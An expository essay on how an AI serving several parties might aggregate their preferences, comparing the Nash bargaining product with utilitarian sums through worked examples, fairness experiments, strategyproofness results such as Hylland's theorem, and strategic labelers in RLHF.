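When two people bargain, their fallback is whatever will happen if they walk away. An AI that serves several parties often has no such fallback, so its designer must choose one. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes one convention from machine learning, where several tasks share a model and "bargain" over each small change to its parameters. The fallback is the status quo, in which the parameters don't change.

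The example of the two sessions shows how much the choice matters. Ada again values the morning at 9 and the evening at 1, and Ben values them at 4 and 6. They can now share a session, and half a session is worth half as much.

| Fallback | Utilities at the fallback (Ada, Ben) | Who gets the morning | Who gets the evening | Final utilities (Ada, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No service | 0, 0 | Ada | Ben | 9, 6 |
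| Equal split, or a coin toss for both sessions | 5, 5 | Ada 90%, Ben 10% | Ben | 8.1, 6.4 |
| Status quo in which Ada has the morning | 9, 0 | Ada | Half each | 9.5, 3 |
| Status quo in which Ben has both | 0, 10 | Ben | Ben | 0, 10 |

A status quo fallback protects what people already have, whether or not they should have it. In the last row, Ben can't gain, so Ada gets nothing. A fallback of no service hurts people who depend on the assistant more than people who can afford another one, even though it is the same event for everyone, so it can bring back the advantage that Rawls objected to.

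An equal split guarantees that nobody does worse than an equal share, but it requires something divisible. The designer can instead pick a party at random and let it decide everything, which also works for a yes-or-no question. The fallback then depends on what each party would do with full control. A party whose favourite outcome would ruin the others lowers their fallbacks and so strengthens its own position. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also point out that the random choice doesn't give a well-defined fallback if Ada has two equally good favourites that Ben ranks far apart. Parties may also have reasons to lie about their fallbacks.

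The fallback could instead be the worst available outcome for each party, but then the decision can depend on an option that nobody would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all species and one that counts only humans. The two theories score cash transfers at 10 and 10, a vegan leafleting campaign at 20 and 0, and disease control at 15 and 9. If he has equal confidence in both theories, the fallback is (10, 0) and the product selects disease control. Adding a cruel experiment on rats, which scores −50 and 0, lowers the fallback to (−50, 0), and the product then selects cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding this by ignoring any option that is worse than another for some theory and better for none.

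A very bad fallback can even give the decision to a tiny minority. Suppose 99 users prefer policy X and one prefers policy Y. If the fallback for each user is the policy they like less, the product is highest for a lottery that gives X a 99 percent chance. Now suppose the fallback is a shutdown of the service. For each of the 99, getting Y instead of a shutdown is worth 200 times as much as getting X instead of Y. The hundredth user considers a shutdown no worse than X. Raising Y's chance from 99 to 100 percent then increases the hundredth user's gain by about 1 percent and lowers each other user's gain by only 0.005 percent. Together, the 99 reductions lower the product by only about half a percent, so the product is highest when Y is certain.

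Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition under which a theory held with only 1 percent confidence decides everything. They leave open whether this is objectionable. For the designer of an AI, it means that the Nash product has utility monsters of its own, whose influence comes from where the zeros are set. Suppose the fallback is far worse for everyone than any available option, like the death of every member of society in Kaneko and Nakamura. Each party's gain over the fallback then differs by only a small percentage between options, and the product behaves almost like a sum in which each party's utilities are divided by its distance from the fallback, so the choice of zero determines each party's unit.

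### Garrabrant's case for geometric averaging

So far, the main argument for the product has been that it avoids comparisons that nobody can make. Garrabrant (2022) makes a positive case for it in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, a post he describes as "mostly propaganda for the Nash Bargaining solution" and the first in a series on what he calls geometric rationality. The idea is to average gains geometrically, by multiplying n gains and taking the nth root. The root rises whenever the product does, so the outcome with the highest geometric average also has the highest Nash product.

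Garrabrant imagines someone who must choose for everybody without knowing which person they will be. A utilitarian in this position maximises average utility, and needs to know the probability of being each person and the scale of each person's utilities. An egalitarian maximises the utility of the worst-off person, and needs to know the scale and zero point of each person's utilities. Garrabrant thinks there is some hope of settling the probabilities and the zero points, but has no independent way to set the scales.

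Badly chosen utility scales can create monsters under either a utilitarian or an egalitarian rule. In one example, Cookie Monster gets an enormous number of units of utility from each cookie, so the utilitarian gives him nearly all the cookies. Oscar the Grouch can never get more than a tiny fraction of a unit from anything, so he is always the worst off, and the egalitarian devotes nearly everything to him.

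His central result is that if everyone can gain at once and lotteries are available, some choice of scales makes the utilitarian and the egalitarian agree on the Nash solution. These scales come from Nash's own argument and make each person's gain at the Nash solution equal to 1. No available outcome then has a higher average gain, which satisfies the utilitarian. Therefore no outcome can give everyone more than 1, which satisfies the egalitarian.

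Garrabrant first claimed that the Nash solution was almost the only outcome with this property, but corrected the claim after Caspar Oesterheld asked about it in the comments. With three or more people, someone with a very small scale can be the worst off whatever the others get, and then many divisions among the others satisfy both rules. The Nash solution is the only such outcome if the egalitarian also requires everyone to have equal utility.

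The agreement doesn't provide independent evidence for the scales, because the proof derives them from the product's own choice. The scales also change with the options. Suppose the assistant adds a midday session, which Ada values at 9 and Ben at 0, while the fallback is still no service. Ada gets the midday session, but the product now gives Ben a quarter of the morning. Ada's utility is then 15.75 and Ben's is 7. Ada loses part of the morning because she gained a session that nobody else wanted. People who care about everyone's overall gains may think this fair. But if Ada already had the midday session and the designer counted it in her fallback, she would keep the whole morning.

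The Nash product also favours compromise, which many people find attractive. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who can't decide whether to give his charity budget to fighting poverty or to animal welfare and would like to split it. The product supports splitting even if each theory values the last dollar given to a cause as much as the first. But a lottery that sends the whole budget to one cause, with probabilities equal to the shares in the split, scores just as well. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would accept the lottery. For this reason, and because of the problem with grouping decisions, they tentatively prefer a weighted sum with the theories on a common scale.

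Favouring lotteries also makes the product violate the gambling conditions. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, emphasise that any rule that requires equal utilities in a symmetric problem has the same fault. They would rather keep the conditions and add normalised gains. But if Ada and Ben have identical claims to one session, the sum of normalised gains ranks giving it to Ada outright as equal to tossing a coin. Someone who thinks Ben deserved a chance has a reason to side with Garrabrant.

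*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* raises a different difficulty. Alice and Bob divide tokens that are worth more money to one of them than to the other, and maximizing the product gives each the same number. Suppose there are 100 tokens, worth $1 each to Alice and $3 each to Bob, and each person values every additional dollar as much as the last. The even split gives Alice $50 and Bob $150. Both would do better if Bob took all the tokens and paid Alice $120, which would leave him with $180. If such payments are allowed, maximizing the product gives each of them $150, so Alice gets the entire benefit of the trade. If the even split of tokens is the fallback, the product multiplies their gains over that split, and maximizing it gives Alice $100 and Bob $200.

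## When stakes should count, and what people judge fair

If Alice and Bob can make side payments, the one with more at stake can pay the other to agree. In a single yes-or-no decision without payments, a party that cares far more than the others has nothing to trade, and the Nash product gives the difference in stakes no weight.

### One decision with very unequal stakes

An AI system that manages a block of 100 flats has to schedule a power cut for tonight or tomorrow. One resident relies on an electric breathing machine and can't get a backup battery before the morning. The other 99 would find tonight slightly more convenient. Suppose everyone accepts a common scale on which waiting until tomorrow is worth 1,000 to the first resident and a cut tonight is worth 1 to each of the others. Tomorrow totals 1,000 and tonight totals 99, so maximising the sum means waiting.

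For the product, take each resident's fallback to be the option they like less. Either definite choice then leaves somebody with no gain, so both products are zero and the rule turns to a lottery. If p is the chance of waiting, the first resident expects to gain 1,000p and each of the others 1 − p. The product is

1,000p × (1 − p)^99

The logarithm of this has slope 1/p − 99/(1 − p), which is zero when p is 1/100. The resident with the breathing machine therefore gets a 1 percent chance of the safe option. The expected total is about 108, compared with 1,000 when utilities are added.

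Because of scale invariance, the lottery would be the same if the first resident had 1 at stake, or a million. When m people want one option and n want the other, maximizing the product gives the first option a probability of m/(m + n), which is a lottery weighted by headcount. With one person on each side and stakes of 100 and 1, the lottery is a coin toss, and the expected total is 50.5, compared with 100 if the option with the larger stake were chosen for certain.

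A supporter of the product could reply that nobody can verify a number like 1,000. That is a good reply when two users both say they badly want the morning session, since nobody can compare their claims and a coin toss is a reasonable way to decide. But anyone can see that losing the breathing machine is worse than having a less convenient evening, so the reply is poor in that case.

The sum doesn't reliably protect this resident either. If the block had 1,001 other residents who each gained 1 from a power cut tonight, cutting the power tonight would give the higher total. People who think no number of small conveniences could justify the risk are relying on a judgement about the kind of interest at stake, and neither rule includes that judgement.

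### Urgency and expensive tastes

In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) calls a standard for comparing people's gains and losses subjective if it depends only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. He argues that subjective standards conflict strongly with our intuitions about how urgent people's claims are. In his example, which Cohen (1989) quotes in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, a man would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. This doesn't make his claim to help with the monument as strong as a claim to help with getting enough to eat, even if both would require the same sacrifice from other people.

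A utility function based on the man's choices between gambles would correctly rank the monument above the food. Those utilities are useful for deciding what he should do with his own share, and the Nash product uses them this way when it lets parties trade one issue for another. Scanlon's question is how much other people owe the man, and his ranking doesn't determine that.

Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, makes a similar point with the example of a wealthy man writing his will. One of his children is blind, another is a playboy with expensive tastes, a third wants to be a politician, a fourth is a poet with humble needs, and a fifth is a sculptor who works in expensive materials. If the father wants them to have equal welfare, he must leave more to any child who needs more money to reach the same level. Most people accept this for the blind child but not for the playboy, and the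 politician and the sculptor fall somewhere in between. Dworkin concludes that equality should mean equal resources, with allowance for handicaps, rather than equal welfare.

Dworkin is arguing against equal welfare, not the utilitarian sum. A father who maximized the sum would tend to give the playboy less than his siblings, because each pound adds less to his welfare. But if blindness also reduces what each pound can do, he would give the blind child less for the same reason. Looking only at how efficiently his children turn money into welfare, he can't distinguish a disability from a taste for champagne.

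Philosophers disagree about where to draw that line. In another of Dworkin's examples, Louis has trained himself to need old claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare. Dworkin would refuse him extra money because he thinks equality doesn't require anyone to pay for expensive tastes. Cohen would also refuse, but because Louis chose his expensive taste. Cohen would subsidize Paul, who loves photography but can't afford it, and who can't help hating fishing, which is cheap.

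Scanlon doesn't think the origin of a preference affects the strength of a claim. He regards any interest that a person might or might not have taken up as peripheral, however much it matters to that person. Cohen objects that this makes religion peripheral too, although people treat religious claims as urgent. He also imagines two people with the same expensive interest, which neither can now lose. One developed it knowing the full cost, and the other happened to acquire it. Cohen thinks the second has the better claim.

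Kaplow (2006), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, questions whether cases where people deliberately choose expensive tastes deserve so much attention, since choosing a taste that costs more to satisfy seems irrational. The choice would seem less irrational under a rule that gave people more resources for having such tastes.

An objective standard can't leave out feelings altogether. Cohen notes that egalitarians would give Tiny Tim, the cheerful disabled boy in Dickens, a wheelchair without first asking how unhappy he is. But Cohen also describes a man who can move his arms better than most people but suffers severe pain afterwards. An expensive medicine would prevent the pain, and the pain itself is the reason to give him the medicine. A list of urgent needs that covered only what people can do would leave him out.

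Scanlon himself was unsure how to justify the objective standard. He thought we do seem to use one, but that the reasons for doing so appear "inconclusive and possibly circular".

### What a shared standard would ask of an AI

An AI that followed Scanlon would have to record what each request is for, as well as how much the party wants it. In the power cut, it would record that a resident needs the machine to breathe and has no battery until the morning. It should give these facts the same weight whether the resident pleads or mentions them in passing. Another resident should not get priority for calling an evening without power unbearable, but would have a claim if the power cut would spoil their insulin. The system would also need a way to check what residents tell it.

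Somebody has to decide which needs belong on the list, such as whether a religious duty, a career or a long-standing promise counts, and rank them for when the system can't meet them all. Like the sum, this requires interpersonal comparisons, but they are between kinds of interest, which a community can debate in public without measuring how strongly each resident feels.

The designer could then use another rule for the rest. *Fair Division with Uncertain Needs and Tastes* (Tesfatsion 1985) considers a simple version that meets everyone's subsistence needs first and divides what remains equally.

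### The same fruit as vitamins and as a treat

The distinction between needs and tastes also appears when researchers ask people to divide things. For *On dividing justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) added a question to the end of the Hebrew University's entrance examination. Most respondents were young native-born Israelis who applied between 1978 and 1980. Each had five minutes to choose, from a short list, a just way to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between two people, Jones and Smith.

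In the first version, both men want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from either. If Jones receives 8 grapefruit and Smith receives everything else, each gets 800 milligrams, and 82 percent of respondents chose this division. Only 2 percent gave Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, for 1,200 and 600 milligrams. Yet the second division has the largest sum and, if the fallback is that neither man gets any fruit, also the largest product.

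In other versions, the researchers lowered Smith's figure or replaced vitamins with tastes. In the taste versions, the figures were the most each man would pay, in cents, for a pound of the fruit. In this table, "equal benefit" means equal amounts of vitamin or equal willingness to pay.

| What the figures measure | Jones's figure for grapefruit | Smith's figure for either fruit | Respondents | Chose equal benefit | Chose the largest sum and product |
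|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamins | 100 | 50 | 163 | 82% | 2% |
| Vitamins | 100 | 20 | 146 | 82% | 3% |
| Vitamins | 100 | 9.1 | 52 | 38% | 12% |
| Willingness to pay | 100 | 50 | 122 | 28% | 35% |
| Willingness to pay | 100 | 20 | 102 | 6% | 47% |

The second row is nearly a direct test of scale invariance. Reducing Smith's figure from 50 to 20 multiplies all his utilities by 0.4, so the division with the largest product stays the same. But 82 percent of respondents now gave Jones only 4 grapefruit, which leaves each man with 400 milligrams. They took the lower figure to mean that Smith's body had become worse at using the fruit and he needed more of it.

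The egalitarian rule compensates Smith for this change, but maximizing the sum or the product of utilities does not. Most respondents followed the egalitarian rule when the question was about vitamins.

Respondents didn't always favour equal benefit. When Smith's figure was 9.1, equal benefit would have left Jones with 2 grapefruit and about 200 milligrams, and most respondents chose something else. When the question was about tastes, few wanted to compensate Smith for being willing to pay less. At 20 cents, 47 percent chose the division with the largest sum and product, but they may have had either rule in mind, or neither. The shift towards Jones was also less clear than the 47 percent suggests, because the proportion who gave him at least 8 grapefruit fell from 87 to 75 percent.

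Responses followed a third pattern when Jones and Smith merely believed that the fruits contained those amounts of the vitamin and nobody knew the truth. About a third of 145 respondents divided both fruits equally. Just over half chose the division in which each man believes he is getting 800 milligrams, even though the two figures come from incompatible beliefs. Economists and graduate students in economics, who had weeks to think about the question, answered in much the same way. People will evidently compare numbers between individuals even when it isn't clear that the comparison means anything, so an AI shouldn't assume the comparison is sound just because users find it natural.

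Yaari and Bar-Hillel also found that people's judgements depend on more than utilities, even when both versions are about needs. In the last version, grapefruit contain a vitamin that only Jones needs, and avocados contain another that Smith needs and that Jones needs in order to absorb his own. The pairs of benefits available to the two men are the same as in the first version, so any rule based only on utilities must select the same pair. But just 37 percent of 110 respondents now chose 800 milligrams each, and 38 percent chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith. The second division gives Jones all the grapefruit and each man 6 avocados, and it may have seemed fair because it equally splits the only fruit that both men need. The lists of options differed slightly between the two versions because the researchers left out an option by mistake.

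The questions were hypothetical, and respondents may have treated an examination question as a puzzle with a correct answer. They could also see the vitamin totals beside each option, which may have drawn their attention to the equal totals. But Yaari and Bar-Hillel got similar answers from lecture audiences in Israel and the United States.

### Three groups and three proposals

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared the sum and the product more directly. They asked participants in the United States to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three equally large groups. Depending on the scenario, the proposals would shorten the wait for an appointment, shorten the journey to it, reduce its cost or lengthen people's lives. Participants saw how much each group would gain and chose the "best compromise".

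One scenario offered these reductions in the cost of a medical visit, in dollars.

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

There were four groups of 102 participants. One group saw only the numbers, and the others also saw a chart whose areas represented the sums, a chart whose volumes represented the products, or both. Each group gave 216 responses to scenarios in which the rules disagreed. Depending on the group, 116 to 165 of these responses followed the product and 24 to 38 followed the sum. Support for the product was lowest without charts and highest with the area chart, although one might have expected that chart to increase support for the sum.

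The answers without charts are harder to interpret. Of those 216 responses, 116 followed the product, 37 followed the sum, and the other 63 were for a proposal that neither rule recommends. When both rules recommended the same proposal, only 56 of 132 responses were for it, not far above the 44 expected from guessing. With charts, the figure was between 85 and 100.

Moore and colleagues also gave the task to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. The best performer, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But in scenarios where the rules agreed, like the one in the table, it chose their shared answer significantly more often than chance only when it was told how to calculate the product. Smaller models were closer to chance. These were early models, so the results are not evidence about current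 ones.

Moore and colleagues applied both rules to three existing datasets to see how often the choice between them matters in practice. The rules disagreed in 1 percent of cases from NLPositionality, which records how people from different backgrounds judge pieces of text, and in 0.7 percent from Moral Machines, which is about whom a driverless car should spare. For Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of everyday dilemmas and the values that bear on them, they report 15 percent, but the accompanying counts, 1,521 out of 98,694, come to about 1.5 percent. They call all these figures rough because the rate depends heavily on the form of the numbers. The rules disagreed in 17 percent of their own random scenarios, where gains ranged from 1 to 101.

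### A liking for the product or for equality

The main results come from scenarios in which every gain was 1, 51 or 101. With three equal groups and only those values, the rules disagree outright only when one proposal gives two groups 101 and the third 1, and the other gives every group 51. The sum favours the first proposal and the product favours the second. Anyone who likes equal shares will choose the second, whether or not they would accept the product rule in other cases. The phrase "best compromise" may also have encouraged people to look for a middle option.

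Moore and colleagues tested other explanations. Participants chose the proposal with the highest product more often than the one that was best for the worst-off group, and they also preferred the highest product in the random scenarios. They preferred it to the proposal chosen by a sum with a penalty for inequality, too, whenever the two rules gave different results, however large the penalty. But at two of the settings the rules always gave the same result, so the experiment can't distinguish a preference for the product from a moderate dislike of inequality.

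The choice of zero matters here too. Suppose the gains in the table are extra years of life, and everyone already expects to live for another 40. If the designer multiplies each person's total remaining years instead of the years gained, proposal two scores 41 × 141 × 141, or 815,121, and proposal three scores 91 × 91 × 91, or 753,571. The unequal proposal now has the higher product, although the gains are the same.

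The study provides even less evidence about whether people approve of ignoring stakes. Within each scenario, all the gains were in the same unit, so participants could compare a dollar for one group with a dollar for another, or a year of life with a year of life. These comparisons didn't require the product's independence of units. To test that property, the researchers would have had to offer the groups different kinds of gains.

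Suppose the first group's numbers are minutes saved on the journey to a doctor, while the other groups' numbers are extra years of life. Proposal two saves the first group 1 minute and gives everyone else 101 years. Proposal three saves the first group 51 minutes and gives everyone else 51 years. The products are the same as before, so the Nash product still selects proposal three. Compared with proposal two, each member of two groups loses 50 years of life so that each member of the third can save another 50 minutes. Most of the participants would probably not have called this the best compromise, and the responses to Smith's falling vitamin figure suggest the same.

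In earlier experiments, too, people's choices depended heavily on the alternatives. Moore and colleagues cite work by Justin Bruner in which participants preferred the largest total to the best result for the worst off. Most of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents made the opposite choice for vitamins. Moore and colleagues found only one previous comparison of the sum and the product, a 1993 study by Ken Binmore and co-authors, who had more difficulty pushing participants towards the sum's answer than towards the product's.

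Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Moore and colleagues' study. The closest later evidence is in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*. Malter and Metcalfe asked people whether two outcomes that rational parties might agree on were moral. More than 80 percent judged one outcome immoral, and a plurality said the same of the other. Malter and Metcalfe refer both to Nash's bargaining solution and to Nash equilibria, and an equilibrium need not have the highest product of gains. So their result gives reason to doubt that people consider an agreement moral just because it is rational, but it doesn't show how people would judge the outcome with the highest product when one party has far more at stake.

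## What a party gains by exaggerating under each rule

A rule that counts stakes gives every party a reason to overstate them. Suppose an assistant can give one session to either Ada or Ben, and on a common scale the session is worth 3 to Ada and 2 to Ben. If the designer adds utilities and both report honestly, Ada gets the session. But Ben can win it by reporting 4, and Ada can win it back by reporting 5. They can keep raising their reports indefinitely because there is no penalty for reporting a higher number.

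When utilities are added, one exaggerated report can overturn a good decision. In the power cut, the resident with the breathing machine has 1,000 at stake and each of the other 99 has 1. If 98 of them report honestly and one claims 1,000, the total for cutting the power tonight is 1,098, which exceeds the resident's 1,000, and the resident loses the machine.

A cap on reports stops the escalation, but then everyone reports the cap. If the cap is 1,000, the totals are 99,000 for tonight and 1,000 for tomorrow, so the sum reflects only how many people prefer each option. This is even worse for the resident than the Nash product, which left a 1 percent chance of the safe option.

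With three or more options, whether a party should overstate or understate a value depends on what the others do. Suppose reports run from 0 to 1 and Ben's true values are 1, 0.6 and 0. He should report 1 for his middle option if he expects a close race between it and his worst, and 0 if he expects a close race between it and his favourite. In both cases, the designer doesn't learn that the true value is 0.6.

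### Hylland's theorem

A rule is strategyproof if no party can gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever the others report. In an unpublished 1980 paper, Aanund Hylland proved that such a rule can make little use of reported intensities. His theorem concerns a single decision for everyone, with at least three possible outcomes and no payments. The parties can have any von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The rule can use lotteries, but it must choose an outcome for certain if everyone ranks that outcome first. *Robust Mechanism Design and Dominant Strategy Voting Rules* (Börgers and Smith, 2011) states the result that, under these conditions, the only strategyproof rules are random dictatorships, in which each party has a fixed probability of being drawn and the drawn party's favourite outcome is chosen.

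Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance*, had already proved a similar theorem for rules that use only rankings. Hylland showed that rules that use utilities can't do better, even though they have more information.

*Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a shorter proof, and Dutta and colleagues corrected one step of it in 2008. The main ideas are easiest to follow with two parties. Suppose Ada and Ben must choose a formal, neutral or casual style for their shared assistant. Ada's favourite is formal. Ben's is casual, but he likes formal almost as much. If Ben also named formal as his favourite, the rule would have to choose it, so an honest answer must get him a result he likes at least as much as formal. The rule can therefore give neutral almost no probability and must divide the rest between formal and casual. Ada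 wants formal to have as high a chance as possible, whether her preference is strong or slight. If claiming a strong preference raised that chance, she would always claim one, so the division can't depend on how much she cares. Suppose it is half and half.

Suppose that both regard neutral as a close second, and that the rule therefore gives neutral some chance. The chances of formal and casual then add up to less than one, so at least one of them, say casual, has a chance below one half. Now suppose instead that Ada's true favourite is neutral, with formal close behind and casual far worse. If she is honest, neutral and casual get half each, by the earlier argument. If she pretends that formal is her favourite, casual's chance falls below one half, which is what she most wants. A rule that rewards compromise therefore gives people who sincerely favour the compromise a reason to pose as extremists.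 The rule can remove that reason only by giving the compromise no chance.

This makes random dictatorship very wasteful. In an example from Dutta and colleagues, 1,000 voters each have a different favourite but share a second choice, which a random dictatorship never selects. If the second choice is worth 0.99 to everyone and other people's favourites are worth nothing, each voter can expect 0.001 from an equal lottery, compared with 0.99 from the second choice. The theorem's requirement about unanimous favourites doesn't rule this out. Gibbard found that a strategyproof rule based on rankings can guarantee an efficient lottery only by making one person a permanent dictator.

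A random dictatorship therefore discards more information than the Nash product. Both ignore comparisons between parties, but a random dictatorship also ignores everything about each party's preferences except its favourite option.

Weakening the theorem's assumptions allows some other rules. Dutta and colleagues show that this happens if any two outcomes that a party values differently must differ in value by some minimum amount. As that minimum shrinks, these rules approach random dictatorship wherever they converge. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) requires only that parties with certain utility functions cannot gain by lying. With 102 voters, no efficient rule of this kind can guarantee that a favourite shared by 101 of them is chosen if the gap between a voter's first and second choices is at most a hundredth of the gap between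 the second and third. Ties are a further problem, because *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of random dictatorship to people with tied preferences is both efficient and strategyproof.

Börgers and Smith allow a party's best report to depend on what it believes about the others. For two parties, they find rules under which each party always expects to do at least as well as under random dictatorship, and sometimes better. But those expectations may be mistaken. Judged by the parties' actual preferences, any rule that raises the total in some cases lowers it in others.

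### Lies about scale and lies about shape

The theorem covers decisions with one outcome for everyone. Honest reporting is easier to achieve when the parties divide goods and each cares only about its own share, though the Nash product doesn't guarantee it. Under the product, Ada gains nothing by multiplying all her utilities by ten, but she can gain by changing the ratio between them.

Suppose Ada values a morning session and an evening session at 1 each, while Ben values the morning at 3 and the evening at 1. They can share a session, and the fallback is no service. If both are honest, the product gives Ada the whole evening and Ben the whole morning, for utilities of 1 and 3. Now Ada reports 2 for the morning and 1 for the evening. If she gets the evening and a share x of the morning, the product of the reported utilities is

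(1 + 2x) × 3(1 − x)

The slope is 3 − 12x, so the best x is 1/4. Ada's true utility rises from 1 to 1.25, and Ben's falls from 3 to 2.25.

A bigger lie gets Ada more of the morning, with her share approaching a third as her reported ratio approaches Ben's 3 to 1. If she goes past 3, she appears to care more about the morning than Ben does, so she gets two thirds of it and none of the evening. Her true utility is then 0.67, less than she would get by being honest. To lie well, she therefore needs to know Ben's preferences. This requirement protects the rule when people fill in forms by hand, but less so when software agents can learn about one another and calculate the best report.

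Parties can also misreport how quickly their returns diminish. In the earlier pie example, the agent with diminishing returns got a third, but it would have got half by claiming that every slice was worth as much to it as the last. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) recounts a 1979 result by Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian. If everyone knows how the parties rank the goods, and the parties can misreport only their attitudes to risk, each does best to report the least concave utility function that fits the ranking. With a single good, everyone therefore claims constant returns, and maximizing the product divides the good equally. Everyone also makes the same claim under the capped sum, but there the larger group wins.

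*Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) examines two parties who divide several goods and can misreport their preferences. One possible equilibrium of their reports gives the division they would reach if each had the same budget and bought goods at market prices according to their true preferences.

For example, Ben can protect himself by claiming to value the two sessions equally, as Ada truly does. Many divisions then have the same product, and in Sobel's model the parties' strategies also settle such ties. Suppose the tie goes to the division that gives Ben the morning and Ada the evening. If Ada claims to prefer the morning, she gets it instead of the evening, but she gains nothing because she values them equally. Ben lied, but the division is the same one honest reports would have produced. This is only one equilibrium, however, and it depends on how the tie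 is broken. Kıbrıs extends the result to larger groups, provided that everyone prefers having some of every good to going without any one of them.

### How much a lie can gain

The relative gain from lying is limited under the product but not under the sum, where someone who would get nothing by being honest can get everything by lying. Bei, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation*, measure this gain by the incentive ratio, which is the most a party can get by lying divided by what it would get by being honest. Under the product, the ratio is 2 for divisible goods whose value to each party grows in proportion to the amount.

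The proof starts with the goods Ada obtained by lying. She can give up a suitably chosen half of them, by value, so that an honest division of the goods still in use would give her at least the half she kept. Returning the other goods to the pool can't reduce anyone's utility under the product rule. So honesty gives Ada at least half the value she got by lying.

A party in a large group can nearly reach this limit. In one of their examples, ten parties divide three goods. The first party values the goods at 10, 9 and 0, and each of the other parties values them at 0, 1 and 9. If the first party is honest, it gets only the first good, worth 10. If it reports almost no interest in that good and otherwise copies the others' values, it gets the first good and nearly all of the second, worth almost 19 together. The best lie here is to understate a preference, because a party that hides its enjoyment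 of something nobody else wants still receives it and also appears to need compensation. Ada could have done this in the earlier example, where the midday session was worth 9 to her and nothing to Ben. If she had denied caring about it, she would also have kept the whole morning, and her utility would have been 18 instead of 15.75.

Economists have found similar limits for other preferences in Fisher markets, where buyers spend budgets that have no other use. If the budgets are equal, the market reaches the division with the highest Nash product for the kinds of preferences considered here. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016) lists a limit of 2 for buyers who have constant returns or need goods in fixed proportions, and about 1.44 for those who spend a fixed share of their budget on each good. When traders instead bring goods they already own, the gain can be unlimited. *Nash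 Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (2016) finds that when everyone lies and returns are constant, the geometric average of the true utilities at an equilibrium is at least half its highest possible value.

This all assumes the designer knows each party's fallback. Suppose ten users share 100 hours, each user values every hour equally, and everyone's fallback is zero. Maximizing the product gives each user 10 hours. If one user falsely claims to have the equivalent of 90 hours available elsewhere, that user gets 91 hours and the others get 1 each. A designer who uses the product to guard against exaggerated stakes should not let the parties report their own fallbacks.

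### A truthful version that throws goods away

Designers can remove the incentive to lie altogether, at a cost. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, first compute the division with the highest product. They then let each party keep only a fraction of its share and discard the rest. For equally weighted parties, the fraction for party i is

fᵢ = (product of the others' utilities when i takes part) / (product of the others' utilities when i is absent)

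The more a party's presence lowers the others' utilities, the less of its share it keeps. Party i ends up with fᵢ times the utility of its full share, which equals the product of everyone's utilities divided by a number that party i can't affect. The division that maximizes the product is therefore also best for party i, and the rule chooses that division if party i reports honestly.

With the two sessions, Ben's utility is 3 when Ada takes part and would be 4 without her, so Ada keeps three quarters of the evening. Ada's utility is 1 when Ben takes part and would be 2 without him, so Ben keeps half of the morning. This table compares these results with those from the ordinary product and from splitting both sessions equally.

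| Rule | Ada's report (morning, evening) | Ada's true utility | Ben's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 1, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Nash product | 2, 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Truthful version | 1, 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Truthful version | 2, 1 | 0.70 | 1.13 |
| Equal split of both sessions | any | 1 | 2 |

Ada no longer gains by lying, but both users would be better off splitting each session equally, which also removes any reason to lie. The truthful version does better than an equal split when people want different things. If Ada wanted only the evening and Ben only the morning, neither would take time the other wanted, and each would keep a whole session instead of half.

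Cole and colleagues prove that, when parties have equal weight, their first truthful rule gives each one at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, of what the Nash division would give it if everyone reported honestly. When ten equally weighted parties share a single good, each keeps only 39 percent of its tenth, and 61 percent of the good goes to waste. No truthful rule can guarantee more than three quarters of the Nash share with two parties, and that limit falls towards one half as the number of parties grows. For goods in very high demand, a second truthful rule from Cole and colleagues comes much closer to the Nash shares. They also allow unequal weights, but the designer must set them because the parties wouldn't report them honestly.

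A designer can also accept some lying in exchange for less waste. Bei and colleagues describe a range of rules between the ordinary product rule and the truthful version. At the midpoint, a lie raises a party's utility by at most 41 percent, and everyone gets at least 61 percent of the Nash share.

### Strategic feedback in AI training

Training a language model is closer to Hylland's setting than to dividing goods, because everyone gets the same model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human labelers compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who answer dishonestly to influence the result. The paper assumes that each labeler's utility is a weighted sum of known features of a response, such as its length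 or tone.

Two existing methods for learning from people who disagree are provably not strategyproof, meaning that a labeler can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. One of these methods tries to maximize average utility, but in the worst case a single labeler can reduce it almost to zero by claiming to care strongly about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone. With k labelers and no further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average utility, or a tenth with ten labelers. The proof turns each training problem into a vote and applies a theorem related to Hylland's.

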